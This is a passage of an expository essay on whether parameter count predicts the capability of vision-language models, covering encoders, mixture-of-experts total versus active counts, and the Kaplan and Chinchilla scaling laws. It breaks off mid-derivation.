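# Parameter count as a predictor of capability across multimodal model architectures

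## What multimodal models are and why their size might matter

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of data. The models discussed here are vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a restaurant receipt and asks for the total, and the model writes out the amount. Like every neural network, a vision-language model consists largely of numbers that its developers set by training. These numbers are called parameters, and the usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, N.

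People often treat parameter count as a measure of quality too. Developers put it in product names, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, which has about 31 billion parameters. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma team writes that its models "rival much larger models", which is impressive only if readers expect larger models to be better. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists models that take in several kinds of data and answer in text, ranging from 1 billion parameters (MiniCPM-V-4.6) to 1 trillion (Kimi K2.5), but size alone doesn't settle which of them is better, so they still need to be tested.

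### Parameters, tokens, training and loss

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long sequence of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The parameters are the values it multiplies by and adds. A new network starts with random parameters, so its output is random too.

To train a language model, developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The model processes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A vision-language model learns in much the same way, but it can also use an image to predict the text.

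Loss is the model's average error in predicting tokens, measured on data held out of training, so a lower loss is better. The standard version is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 1 in 2, the loss on that token is about 0.7; if it was 1 in 100, the loss is about 4.6.

Training costs arithmetic, and the amount has a simple estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at about six operations per parameter per training token. Running a token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. With D for the number of training tokens, that gives the training compute C:

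C ≈ 6ND

By this estimate, training a model with 31 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. Compute depends on both N and D, so two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training.

### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language backbone. The backbone is a language model that does most of the processing. The other two parts convert images into input for the backbone.

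The Gemma team gives a worked example with a limit of ten visual tokens per image. Suppose the image is the receipt. The software first resizes it to 96 by 192 pixels, the closest fit to its original shape within that limit, and cuts it into 72 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. The vision encoder, a separate neural network, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch, taking into account the patches around it. A pooling step then merges each three-by-three block of vectors into one, leaving eight vectors, which are the visual tokens.

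The projector converts the visual tokens into vectors of the same length as the backbone's word vectors. The system then joins them to the tokens of the user's question and passes the combined sequence to the backbone (*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 survey). The backbone processes the whole sequence once, a stage called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next.

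Ten visual tokens would be far too few for a real receipt. The Gemma 4 models accept limits from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image. The older Gemma 3 uses a fixed image size of 896 by 896 pixels, divided into 4,096 patches and pooled into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, one small network does both the merging and the projecting, turning each two-by-two block of vectors into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Even after merging, the image can dominate the input. *AdaptVision* (2025) reports that there are sometimes 20 times as many visual tokens as other input tokens.

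None of this shows up in the parameter count. Raising Gemma 4's visual token budget from 70 to 1,120 gives the backbone sixteen times as many tokens per image without changing N.

The parts can also differ in how they were trained. The Qwen team started with a pre-trained vision encoder and a pre-trained language model, and at first trained only the small network between them, on about 67 billion tokens. It then trained all three parts together. The Gemma team kept its vision encoders frozen throughout pre-training, the long first phase of training, while the backbone's parameters changed. A model's total parameter count includes all of these parameters without distinguishing between them.

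### Differences in architecture

The three-part design is an example of late fusion because a separate network processes the image before the model combines it with the text. An early-fusion model has almost no parameters reserved for images. After one simple conversion, the image patches go into the same network that handles the words.

*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) gives two older examples of early fusion. Fuyu-8B projects raw image patches directly into the main network, while Chameleon first translates images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so that text and images form one stream of tokens. A current example is the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has a single 35-million-parameter conversion step instead of the 550-million-parameter vision encoder used in the larger Gemma 4 models.

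(Usage varies. An and colleagues class Qwen3-VL as "mid-fusion", because it also feeds features from inside the vision encoder into several layers of the backbone. Here late fusion covers any model with a separate vision encoder.)

The compute estimate depends on the type of fusion. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses 6ND for early fusion, but for late fusion it adds six times the encoder's parameters times the tokens the encoder processes. The encoder handles only images and the backbone handles everything, so a parameter in one accounts for a different amount of compute than a parameter in the other.

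Models also differ in how much of the network runs at a time. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. An MoE model therefore has two parameter counts, the total it stores and the active count it uses on any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters for that multimodal model, of which 42 billion (about 5%) are active.

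The gap between total and active parameter counts is large enough to change which of two models counts as larger. One of the Gemma 4 models is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 26 billion total parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. It has more than twice as many total parameters as the dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but less than a third as many active ones.

### Benchmarks and scaling laws

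A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Benchmarks test different abilities. Of those the Gemma team uses, MATH-Vision has math problems with figures, InfographicVQA has questions about the contents of infographics, and MMMU-Pro has questions from many academic disciplines. "More capable" therefore has a definite meaning only when we specify which benchmark, or which average of benchmarks, we are using.

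A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of quantities such as parameters, training tokens and compute. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models for their study. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and found that parameters and data were the most common inputs to these formulas, and that most researchers fitted them to the training loss. A scaling law summarises the models used to fit it and may not describe others.

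### The argument from size to capability

People who assume that a larger model is more capable seldom argue for it. Justifying the assumption with scaling laws requires an argument something like the following.

1. Size is one number that means the same thing in every model.
2. Loss falls with size in a known way.
3. The same law holds for models with other architectures.
4. Lower loss means higher scores on the ability in question.

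Therefore, of two models, the larger is the more capable.

The Gemma 4 example already casts some doubt on Premise 1, because which model is larger depends on which parameters one counts.

Premise 2 rests on Kaplan and colleagues, who wrote that they expected larger language models to "perform better". But their preceding sentence is about scaling up model size, data and compute together, and the argument above leaves out data and compute. It needs to account for them, most likely by assuming that the two models had comparable training, which nobody can determine from a parameter count.

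The argument depends most on premise 3 when the two models have different designs. Kaplan and colleagues studied text-only language models, mostly of a single type. Applying their law to a late-fusion MoE model requires assuming that both the form of the formula and its constants stay the same. But two architectures could each follow a smooth curve, with one curve well below the other. A small model on the lower curve could then have less loss than a bigger model on the upper one, even though both followed a scaling law. Sengupta and colleagues caution that scaling laws do not always carry over between architectures.

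Premise 4 is about what loss measures. Shukor and colleagues, for instance, average it over image captions, documents that mix pictures with text, and plain text. The correct total on a receipt is only a few tokens, so a model could lower its average loss considerably by getting better at ordinary prose and still misread the receipt.

The conclusion follows from the scaling laws only if all four premises hold, but it could still be true if one of them is false. For example, companies that can afford to train very large models may also be able to afford better data and more careful testing, so large models would tend to score well for reasons that have little to do with N. The conclusion therefore needs to be checked directly against benchmark scores, whether or not the premises hold.

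### What "predict" can mean

To say that parameter count predicts capability can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Saying that parameter count predicts capability can mean three things. The first is correlation, meaning that larger models tend to score higher across a large collection of models. The second is selection, which is choosing the better of two particular models by comparing their sizes. The third is extrapolation, which is estimating how well a model will do before building it.

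Correlation is by far the easiest of these to achieve. Suppose ten models have about 2 billion parameters and ten have about 200 billion. Every large model outscores every small one, but within each group size is unrelated to score. The correlation across all twenty will be high. Selection by size will also work fairly well across the 190 possible pairs. The larger model will be the better one in all 100 pairs that match a large model with a small one, and in about half of the other 90, for a total of roughly 145 pairs, or 76%. But for a buyer choosing between two models of around 200 billion parameters, selecting by size will do no better than chance.

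Extrapolation requires predicting how well a model will perform, as well as how it will rank against others. Shukor and colleagues, for example, try to forecast the final loss for a given compute budget and work out how best to divide that budget between parameters and training tokens. This requires a fitted formula with the right exponent, which determines how fast loss falls as a quantity such as parameter count grows. The formula predicts loss, so a developer who cares about a task such as reading receipts still has to estimate a benchmark score from it.

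A model family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name, with a largely shared design and training recipe. Because size is the main thing that changes within a family, a difference in scores is reasonable evidence about the effect of size. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because the data, training recipe, architecture and release date may all differ too, and any of these could explain a difference in scores.

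However, models in the same family can differ in more than size. The two smallest Qwen3-VL models have a smaller vision encoder than the rest. The Gemma 4 family includes dense models and an MoE, one of its models has no vision encoder, and only three of its five sizes had audio in their pre-training data. Comparing two Gemma 4 models can therefore mean comparing two architectures.

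## What a parameter count counts

People publish several numbers as a model's size. For a large dense model these differ by a few percent, so it is roughly true that size is one number that means the same thing in every model (Premise 1). For small models and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models they can differ by a factor of two, ten or more.

| Count | What it includes | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
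| Total | Every stored parameter | Memory |
| Active | The parameters the model uses on any one token | Computation per token |
| Non-embedding | Everything except the tables that turn tokens into vectors | Computation per token in a dense model |
| Backbone-only | The language model alone | The cost of handling text |
| Whole-model | The backbone, the projector and any encoders | The cost of the complete system |

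These overlap. A researcher can, for instance, count only the active, non-embedding parameters of the backbone.

Even estimating the memory a model needs from its total parameter count requires knowing how many bits each parameter takes up. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the weights of the 31-billion-parameter model at 64 GB with 16 bits per parameter, but only 19.2 GB after quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. The total count may also affect how many facts a model can store, which has to be tested separately by measuring factual recall.

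Active parameter count only approximates computation, too. Some of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, uses no parameters. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 MoE language models. The designs they sampled used between 7 and 17 operations per active parameter per training token, compared with the standard estimate of six. The gap is widest for narrow models that process long inputs.

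### Why Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings

An embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token's vector takes almost no arithmetic, so a model with a large vocabulary can have many parameters that add very little computation.

Kaplan and colleagues defined N as the number of non-embedding parameters. For their standard design, N is about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where width is the length of the vector that represents each token. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so the embedding table has another 50,257 × width parameters.

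Their reason was empirical. When they plotted loss against the total parameter count, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves, so depth seemed to matter as well. When they left the embeddings out, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

One of their smallest models, for example, had 2 layers and a width of 128, which gives about 0.4 million non-embedding parameters and 6.4 million in the embedding table. Doubling the number of layers would double the non-embedding parameters but raise the total by only about 6%. On a plot against total parameter count, the two models would be nearly the same size, but the deeper one would look much better.

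The N in the original scaling law excludes embedding parameters, so it differs from the number in a product name. The difference is small for large models. Hugging Face's *Qwen3 32B GGUF*, a model card for the language model inside Qwen3-VL-32B, gives 32.8 billion parameters in total and 31.2 billion without embeddings, a difference of 5%. In small models, embeddings can make up more than half of the total.

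### What "E2B" means

The smallest Gemma 4 model is called E2B. The E stands for "effective", and the Gemma team describes the model as having 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5 billion. Its parts are as follows:

| Part of Gemma 4 E2B | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 400 |
| Per-layer embeddings | 2,340 |
| Rest of the backbone | 1,870 |
| Vision encoder | 150 |
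| Audio encoder | 305 |
| Sum | 5,065 |

The ordinary embeddings and the rest of the backbone come to 2.27 billion, so the "effective" count seems to leave out both encoders as well as the per-layer embeddings. By Kaplan and colleagues' definition the backbone would have only 1.87 billion parameters. "How big is E2B?" therefore has at least three reasonable answers: 5.1, 2.3 and 1.9 billion. (There is also a 76-million-parameter drafter, a small network that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can generate text faster. It's there for speed.)

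Per-layer embeddings are an extra lookup table that supplies information about each token to the layers inside the network. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that this table takes up memory and provides no direct signal for anything other than text. The paper's model turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and removing the table improved its results in all three benchmark categories, including by 0.69 points on video. Because this was a search model trained with an intermediate recipe, E2B might not answer questions any better without its table. But the table holds 46% of E2B's parameters, and these provide no direct information about an image, such as a photograph of a receipt.

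The Gemma team gives 4.6 GB as the memory needed for E2B's weights at 16 bits, which is exactly two bytes for each of 2.3 billion parameters. This leaves out the per-layer table, which would add about 4.7 GB at the same precision. A device still has to store the table, though perhaps in slower storage, since each token needs only a few rows.

Some researchers have misread these names. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) lists E2B and E4B as having about 2 billion and 4 billion total parameters, but the actual totals are about 5 billion and 8 billion.

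### Weight sharing

A parameter count can also understate how much a network computes. Suppose a model passes each token twelve times through a single layer of 100 million parameters. It does as much arithmetic as a twelve-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, so the 6ND estimate of its training compute would be too low by a factor of twelve.

Kaplan and colleagues compared standard models with models that reuse parameters in this way. For a given N, the models that reused parameters did slightly better but used more computation per parameter. Their advantage came from this extra computation, which N does not measure.

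A milder form of parameter sharing is common. A language model can use its embedding table a second time at the end of the network, to turn a vector back into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The second use requires extra arithmetic but adds no parameters to the count. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.8 billion parameters for a language model named Qwen3-0.6B and 2.0 billion for one named Qwen3-1.7B. Each difference is about the size of one embedding table, probably because the paper counts the shared table twice.

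### How mixture-of-experts routing works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similarly structured layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's vector separately. In most or all layers, an MoE model replaces the feed-forward network with several smaller ones called experts.

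Qwen3-235B-A22B, the language model inside the largest Qwen3-VL, is a typical case. Hugging Face's *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 FP8*, the model card for one version of it, lists 94 layers and 128 experts, of which 8 are active. In each layer, a token goes through these steps:

1. The attention step updates the token's vector, using the other tokens.
2. The router, a very small network, gives each of the 128 experts a score for this vector.
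3. The eight experts with the highest scores process the vector. The other 120 do nothing for this token.
4. The layer takes a weighted sum of the eight outputs, with weights that depend on the scores, and adds it to the token's vector.
5. The vector goes on to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts.

Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides.

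Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model raises the total parameter count but barely changes the active count if each token still uses the same number of experts. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, or about 6%, but 22 billion of the 235 billion parameters, or about 9%, because every token also uses the attention parameters and other shared parts. If all the experts are the same size, these figures imply that the experts contain roughly 227 billion parameters and the rest of the model roughly 8 billion.

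The active count applies to one token at a time. A photograph and a question together make hundreds of tokens or more, and different tokens go to different experts, so together they may well use most of the network. This is why the whole model normally has to be in memory. The Gemma 4 MoE model's weights take up 52 GB at 16 bits, and any one token uses 7.6 GB of them.

The total can also overstate a model's capability. Training adjusts the router together with the experts, and if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little but still count toward the total. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found that poor balance between experts made models worse overall.

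### How loss depends on the two counts

Several groups have trained large sets of MoE language models and found that both counts affect loss. We therefore can't repair premise 1 by calling one count the size and ignoring the other.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments in which they varied one factor at a time. With N now standing for the total parameter count and Nₐ for the active count, they fitted this formula for the loss L:

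L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/Nₐ^α + h·Nₐ/N + ε

The letters a, b, c, h, α, β and ε are constants that the researchers estimate from the experiments. Each term is a separate contribution to the loss:

- a/N^α shrinks as the total count grows, even if the active count stays the same.
- b/D^β shrinks with more training data.
- c/Nₐ^α shrinks as the active count grows. Its exponent is the same as in the first term because the two came out nearly equal in the fits.
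- h·Nₐ/N is a penalty that grows with the active share of the network.
- ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Surprisingly, a model with more active parameters can be worse than one with fewer, even when both have the same total parameter count and training data. In these experiments, the researchers raised the active count at a fixed total by making the experts larger and fewer. Beyond some point there were too few experts to combine in useful ways, and the loss went up again.

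The formula also gives the best active count. Setting its derivative with respect to Nₐ to zero gives

Nₐ = (αcN/h)^(1/(1+α))

Since α is positive, the exponent is below 1, so the best active count grows more slowly than the total, and larger MoE models should be sparser. Zhao and colleagues use a fuller version of the formula, which also includes the number of active experts and the share of them that every token uses, to estimate that the best active share is 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with a trillion. When they also account for cost, they recommend 5% to 9%. They fitted the formula to models of at most 3.4 billion parameters and checked it on models of up to 9 billion, so the trillion-parameter figure extrapolates by a factor of more than a hundred.

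Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that loss kept falling as the models became sparser, down to an active share of 0.8%, the lowest they tried. Their result differs from that of Zhao and colleagues because the two studies held different things fixed. Tian and colleagues kept the computation per token constant and added experts, so their sparser models had more total parameters, while Zhao and colleagues kept the total constant and changed the active part. Both results fit the formula above, in which adding inactive experts lowers two terms and raises none.

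Neither result gives a ranking when one model has more total parameters and the other has more active ones. The formula's prediction then depends on the sizes of a, c and h, which Zhao and colleagues estimated for one kind of design and one text dataset.

Wan and colleagues studied three designs that used nearly the same computation per token but ranged from 5.28 to 10.02 billion total parameters. They also found that the range of designs with close to the lowest loss widens as training budgets grow. If that continues at commercial scale, two well-made MoE models could differ noticeably in total size and have almost the same loss.

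Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proves an upper limit on the expected error of a simplified class of MoE models. The limit depends on the active count and on a term for the number of possible routes through the network. That term grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts, and the total count doesn't appear at all. This result doesn't establish that the active count is the true size, because it only limits how large the error can get, and another theorem in the paper allows the error to fall as experts are added. The experiments are better evidence, and in them the total clearly mattered.

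All of these experiments used text-only models. Shukor and colleagues, whose multimodal scaling study was mentioned earlier, also fitted a scaling law to sparse early-fusion models, which is relevant to premise 3.

### Is there a "dense-equivalent" size?

One way to keep a single number would be to convert each MoE model's size to that of the dense model that performs equally well. Tian and colleagues provide a measure for this, efficiency leverage, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the MoE model needs to reach it. If both models train on the same data, this is about the ratio of their compute per token, so it can be converted into a dense-equivalent size.

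To test a prediction from their own formula, they trained an MoE model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model ended with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of benchmarks, using less than a seventh of the compute. For that pair, it's fair to say that the MoE model was equivalent to a dense model with at least 6.1 billion parameters, which is about seven times its active count and a third of its total.

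The total and active parameter counts alone are not enough to determine the size of a dense model of comparable capability. One simple estimate is their geometric mean, the square root of total times active. For DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, the estimate is 6.7 billion, and Tian and colleagues describe that model as comparable to a dense 7-billion-parameter one. For their own model, the estimate is 3.9 billion, well short of 6.1 billion.

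Tian and colleagues' formula gives a reason to expect misses like this, because it makes leverage depend on the active share, how finely the designer divides the network into experts, and the training budget. The same design gains more over a dense one when both get more compute, so its dense-equivalent size isn't a fixed number that could be read off a model card. The term "dense-equivalent" is well founded when it reports a measured comparison, but I don't see a rule in these experiments for converting published parameter counts into dense-equivalent sizes.

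### Four models under each way of counting

Two pairs of open models illustrate the problem. Qwen3-VL-32B and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5-38B use the same dense language model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and InternVL3.5-241B-A28B use the same MoE language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The models in each pair differ in size mainly because of their vision encoders. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives about 0.4 billion parameters for the encoder in the two Qwen3-VL models, while Wang and colleagues give 5.5 billion for the one in the two InternVL3.5 models.

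| Model | Whole model, total | Whole model, active | Backbone, total | Backbone, non-embedding | Backbone, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 240.7B | 28B | 235B | 234B | 22B |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | about 235B | about 22B | 235B | 234B | 22B |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.4B | 38.4B | 32.8B | 31.2B | 32.8B |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | about 33B | about 33B | 32.8B | 31.2B | 32.8B |

The two MoE models have six or seven times as many total parameters as the dense ones, but fewer active parameters. InternVL3.5-38B ranks third by total parameters and first by active parameters. If only the backbone is counted, the two dense models tie, and so do the two MoE models. The rule that the larger model is more capable therefore gives opposite predictions for Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B depending on whether one counts total or active parameters, both of which are standard measures.

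The label A28B seems to combine the backbone's 22 billion active parameters with the encoder's 5.5 billion, for a total of 27.5 billion. But no token takes 28 billion parameters' worth of computation to process. A text token passes through only the backbone, which uses 22 billion. For images, the encoder processes 1,024 vectors per section of the picture, which the system then merges into 256 visual tokens for the backbone. Each visual token therefore requires four passes through the encoder (4 × 5.5 = 22 billion) and one through the backbone (another 22 billion), or about 44 billion parameters' worth of computation.

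### One column, several kinds of count

Mixed counts can change how a benchmark result looks. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, asked eight models to count triangles, squares and circles in simple drawings, with up to twenty of each shape and one, two or three kinds of shape per drawing. Their paper includes a table of the models with a single column for the number of parameters. Here are its figures, with the overall share of counts each model got exactly right:

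| Model | Size as listed | What the figure is | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200B | Unofficial | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72B | Total (dense) | 0.53 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 47B | Probably active | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | Total (dense) | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17B | Active | 0.32 |
| GLM-4.5V | 12B | Active | 0.49 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 3B | Active | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | N/A | Undisclosed | 0.47 |

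At least three of the figures are active counts. Guo and colleagues' appendix describes Llama 4 Maverick as an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters. *VTCBench* (2025) describes Kimi-VL-A3B as an MoE model, and "A3B" is the usual way to write an active count of 3 billion. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V has 106 billion parameters in total, of which 12 billion are active. The figure for ERNIE 4.5 is probably also an active count, since Baidu's larger ERNIE 4.5 models are MoE models with 47 billion active parameters.

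The 200 billion for GPT-4o can only be an outside estimate, because OpenAI has never published that model's size, but the table presents it in the same way as the other figures. The identity of one model is also unclear, because the table lists Qwen 2.5 72B while the appendix describes Qwen2-VL 72B, an earlier release.

GLM-4.5V got 49% of the counts right and Gemma 3 27B got 23%. By total parameters, GLM-4.5V is about four times as large as Gemma 3 27B, so the result fits the usual assumption that larger models do better. The table, however, lists GLM-4.5V at 12 billion parameters, less than half the size of Gemma 3 27B, and by that figure the same result would suggest that size doesn't matter for counting. Guo and colleagues also describe Kimi-VL-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick as "smaller, more agile configurations", which is true of their computation per token but not of the memory they need.

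Relabelling the column would help, but it wouldn't make the comparison fair. Using total counts would treat GLM-4.5V's idle experts as equal to Gemma's always-active parameters, and using active counts would ignore those experts. The MoE scaling laws suggest that both would be wrong. Listing both counts for every MoE model would at least let readers see which comparisons depend on which count is used.

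### Models with no published size

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading closed models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes a ranking from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for text as of June 2026, but the table has only dashes for its total and active parameters. It lists both numbers for the open MoE models ranked below it.

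Outsiders can try to estimate undisclosed parameter counts from a model's behaviour, but this uses capability to infer size, when the argument needs size to predict capability. Nondisclosure also limits studies of size and benchmark scores to models whose developers disclose their counts, which excludes many of the strongest models.

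## What Kaplan et al. (2020) found and how it was corrected

Kaplan et al. (2020), from OpenAI, is the usual source for the premise that loss falls with model size in a known way. It found a simple formula linking the two, but the formula covers one architecture and holds only when training data is plentiful. Later researchers also overturned the paper's best-known advice, which was to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger.

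### The experiment

Kaplan and colleagues trained decoder-only Transformers, which predict each token using only the tokens before it, with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. The training text, WebText2, was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A typical run processed about 131 billion tokens, so the model went through the text nearly six times. The team judged the models only by loss and left open whether a lower loss would make them better at useful tasks.

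On logarithmic axes, the final losses fell close to a straight line when plotted against N, which means that they followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. The formula gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and about 2.4 for one with a billion. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

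The trend also held for text that didn't come from Reddit links. The same models had a higher loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text, but the loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate.

The formula has two conditions: there must be ample training data, and training must continue until the loss has almost stopped falling. For cases where data is limited, the team fitted a second formula, in which D is the number of tokens in the dataset:

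L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N is again 0.076 and α_D is 0.103, while N_c and D_c change slightly, to 6.4 × 10¹³ and 1.8 × 10¹³. If N grows while D stays fixed, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at (D_c/D)^α_D. Kaplan et al. estimate that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid this penalty. So even in the original paper, loss depended on both model size and data, and N alone could predict it only when data wasn't the limit.

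Random variation between training runs also hides the effect of small differences in model size. Kaplan et al. report that two runs that differ only in their random starting values end with losses about 0.02 apart. At a loss of 2.4, their formula gives the same difference for two models whose sizes differ by about 12%.

The trend cannot continue forever either, because the formula for L(N) approaches zero as N grows, while some uncertainty about the next word always remains. Kaplan et al. also found that their trends for data and compute contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down by then. They had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

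### What "weakly on model shape" covers

Kaplan et al. (2020) also found that performance depends "very weakly" on a model's shape. They held N fixed and varied the number of layers (adjusting the width to compensate), the size of the feed-forward networks, and the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected performance only slightly. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

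A 3% change in loss corresponds to a much larger change in size, because loss falls slowly as parameters are added. By the team's formula, a model needs about 1.5 times as many parameters to lower its loss by 3%. A bad choice of shape can therefore raise loss about as much as removing a third of the parameters would.

Every model in these tests was a Transformer of the same basic design, so the finding doesn't show that architecture in general is unimportant. Architecture did matter when Kaplan et al. trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-length summary. A Transformer can refer back to each earlier token directly. With the same N, training text and input length, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens, where there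 was more earlier text to use. Two models with the same parameter count could therefore have clearly different losses.

### Images, video and captions

Many of the same researchers soon applied the method to other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers to predict images, video, captioned images and solutions to maths problems, one token at a time. For most of these they needed a formula with a floor:

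L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the floor, and size reduces only the other term, called the reducible loss. Here are some of their fits, with figures for language from earlier work:

| Data | Exponent α for size | Floor L∞ | Exponent of best size against compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | None fitted | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 3.12 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 2.64 | 0.75 |
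| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 2.20 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Image, then caption: the image | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.72 (both parts) |
| Image, then caption: the words | 0.039 | None fitted | 0.72 (both parts) |
| Maths problems | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The last column shows how the model size that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget C changes as C grows. In every domain, that size grew roughly as C^0.7.

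Everything else varied. Doubling N cuts the reducible loss by about 15% on the smallest images but by 9% on images of 32 by 32 pixels from the same collection. The best width was about 100 times the number of layers for language but only about 10 times for images, video and maths, so models for those three should be much deeper for their width.

The captioning models are the closest of these to today's vision-language models, since they process an image and then predict text. Doubling their size cuts the reducible loss on the image by about 10% but the loss on the caption's words by under 3%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the fit for words has no term for irreducible loss. Even so, loss fell with size at different rates within one set of multimodal models.

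### Why Hoffmann and colleagues recommended smaller models

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D. They found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. Under this finding, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times as large and train it on about twice as many tokens.

Developers took much the same approach. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) each trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion.

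Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that all of these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, giving smaller models more tokens so that every model used its full budget. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. This optimal size, N, grew with the compute budget, C, as C^0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

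An exponent of one half means that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about three times as many of each. Chinchilla, the model the team built to test this, was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

One of the three methods was to fit a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Like the earlier mixture-of-experts formula, this one has a floor (E), a term that shrinks as model size grows and a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

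The best split of a budget follows from this formula. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed C who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting that into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

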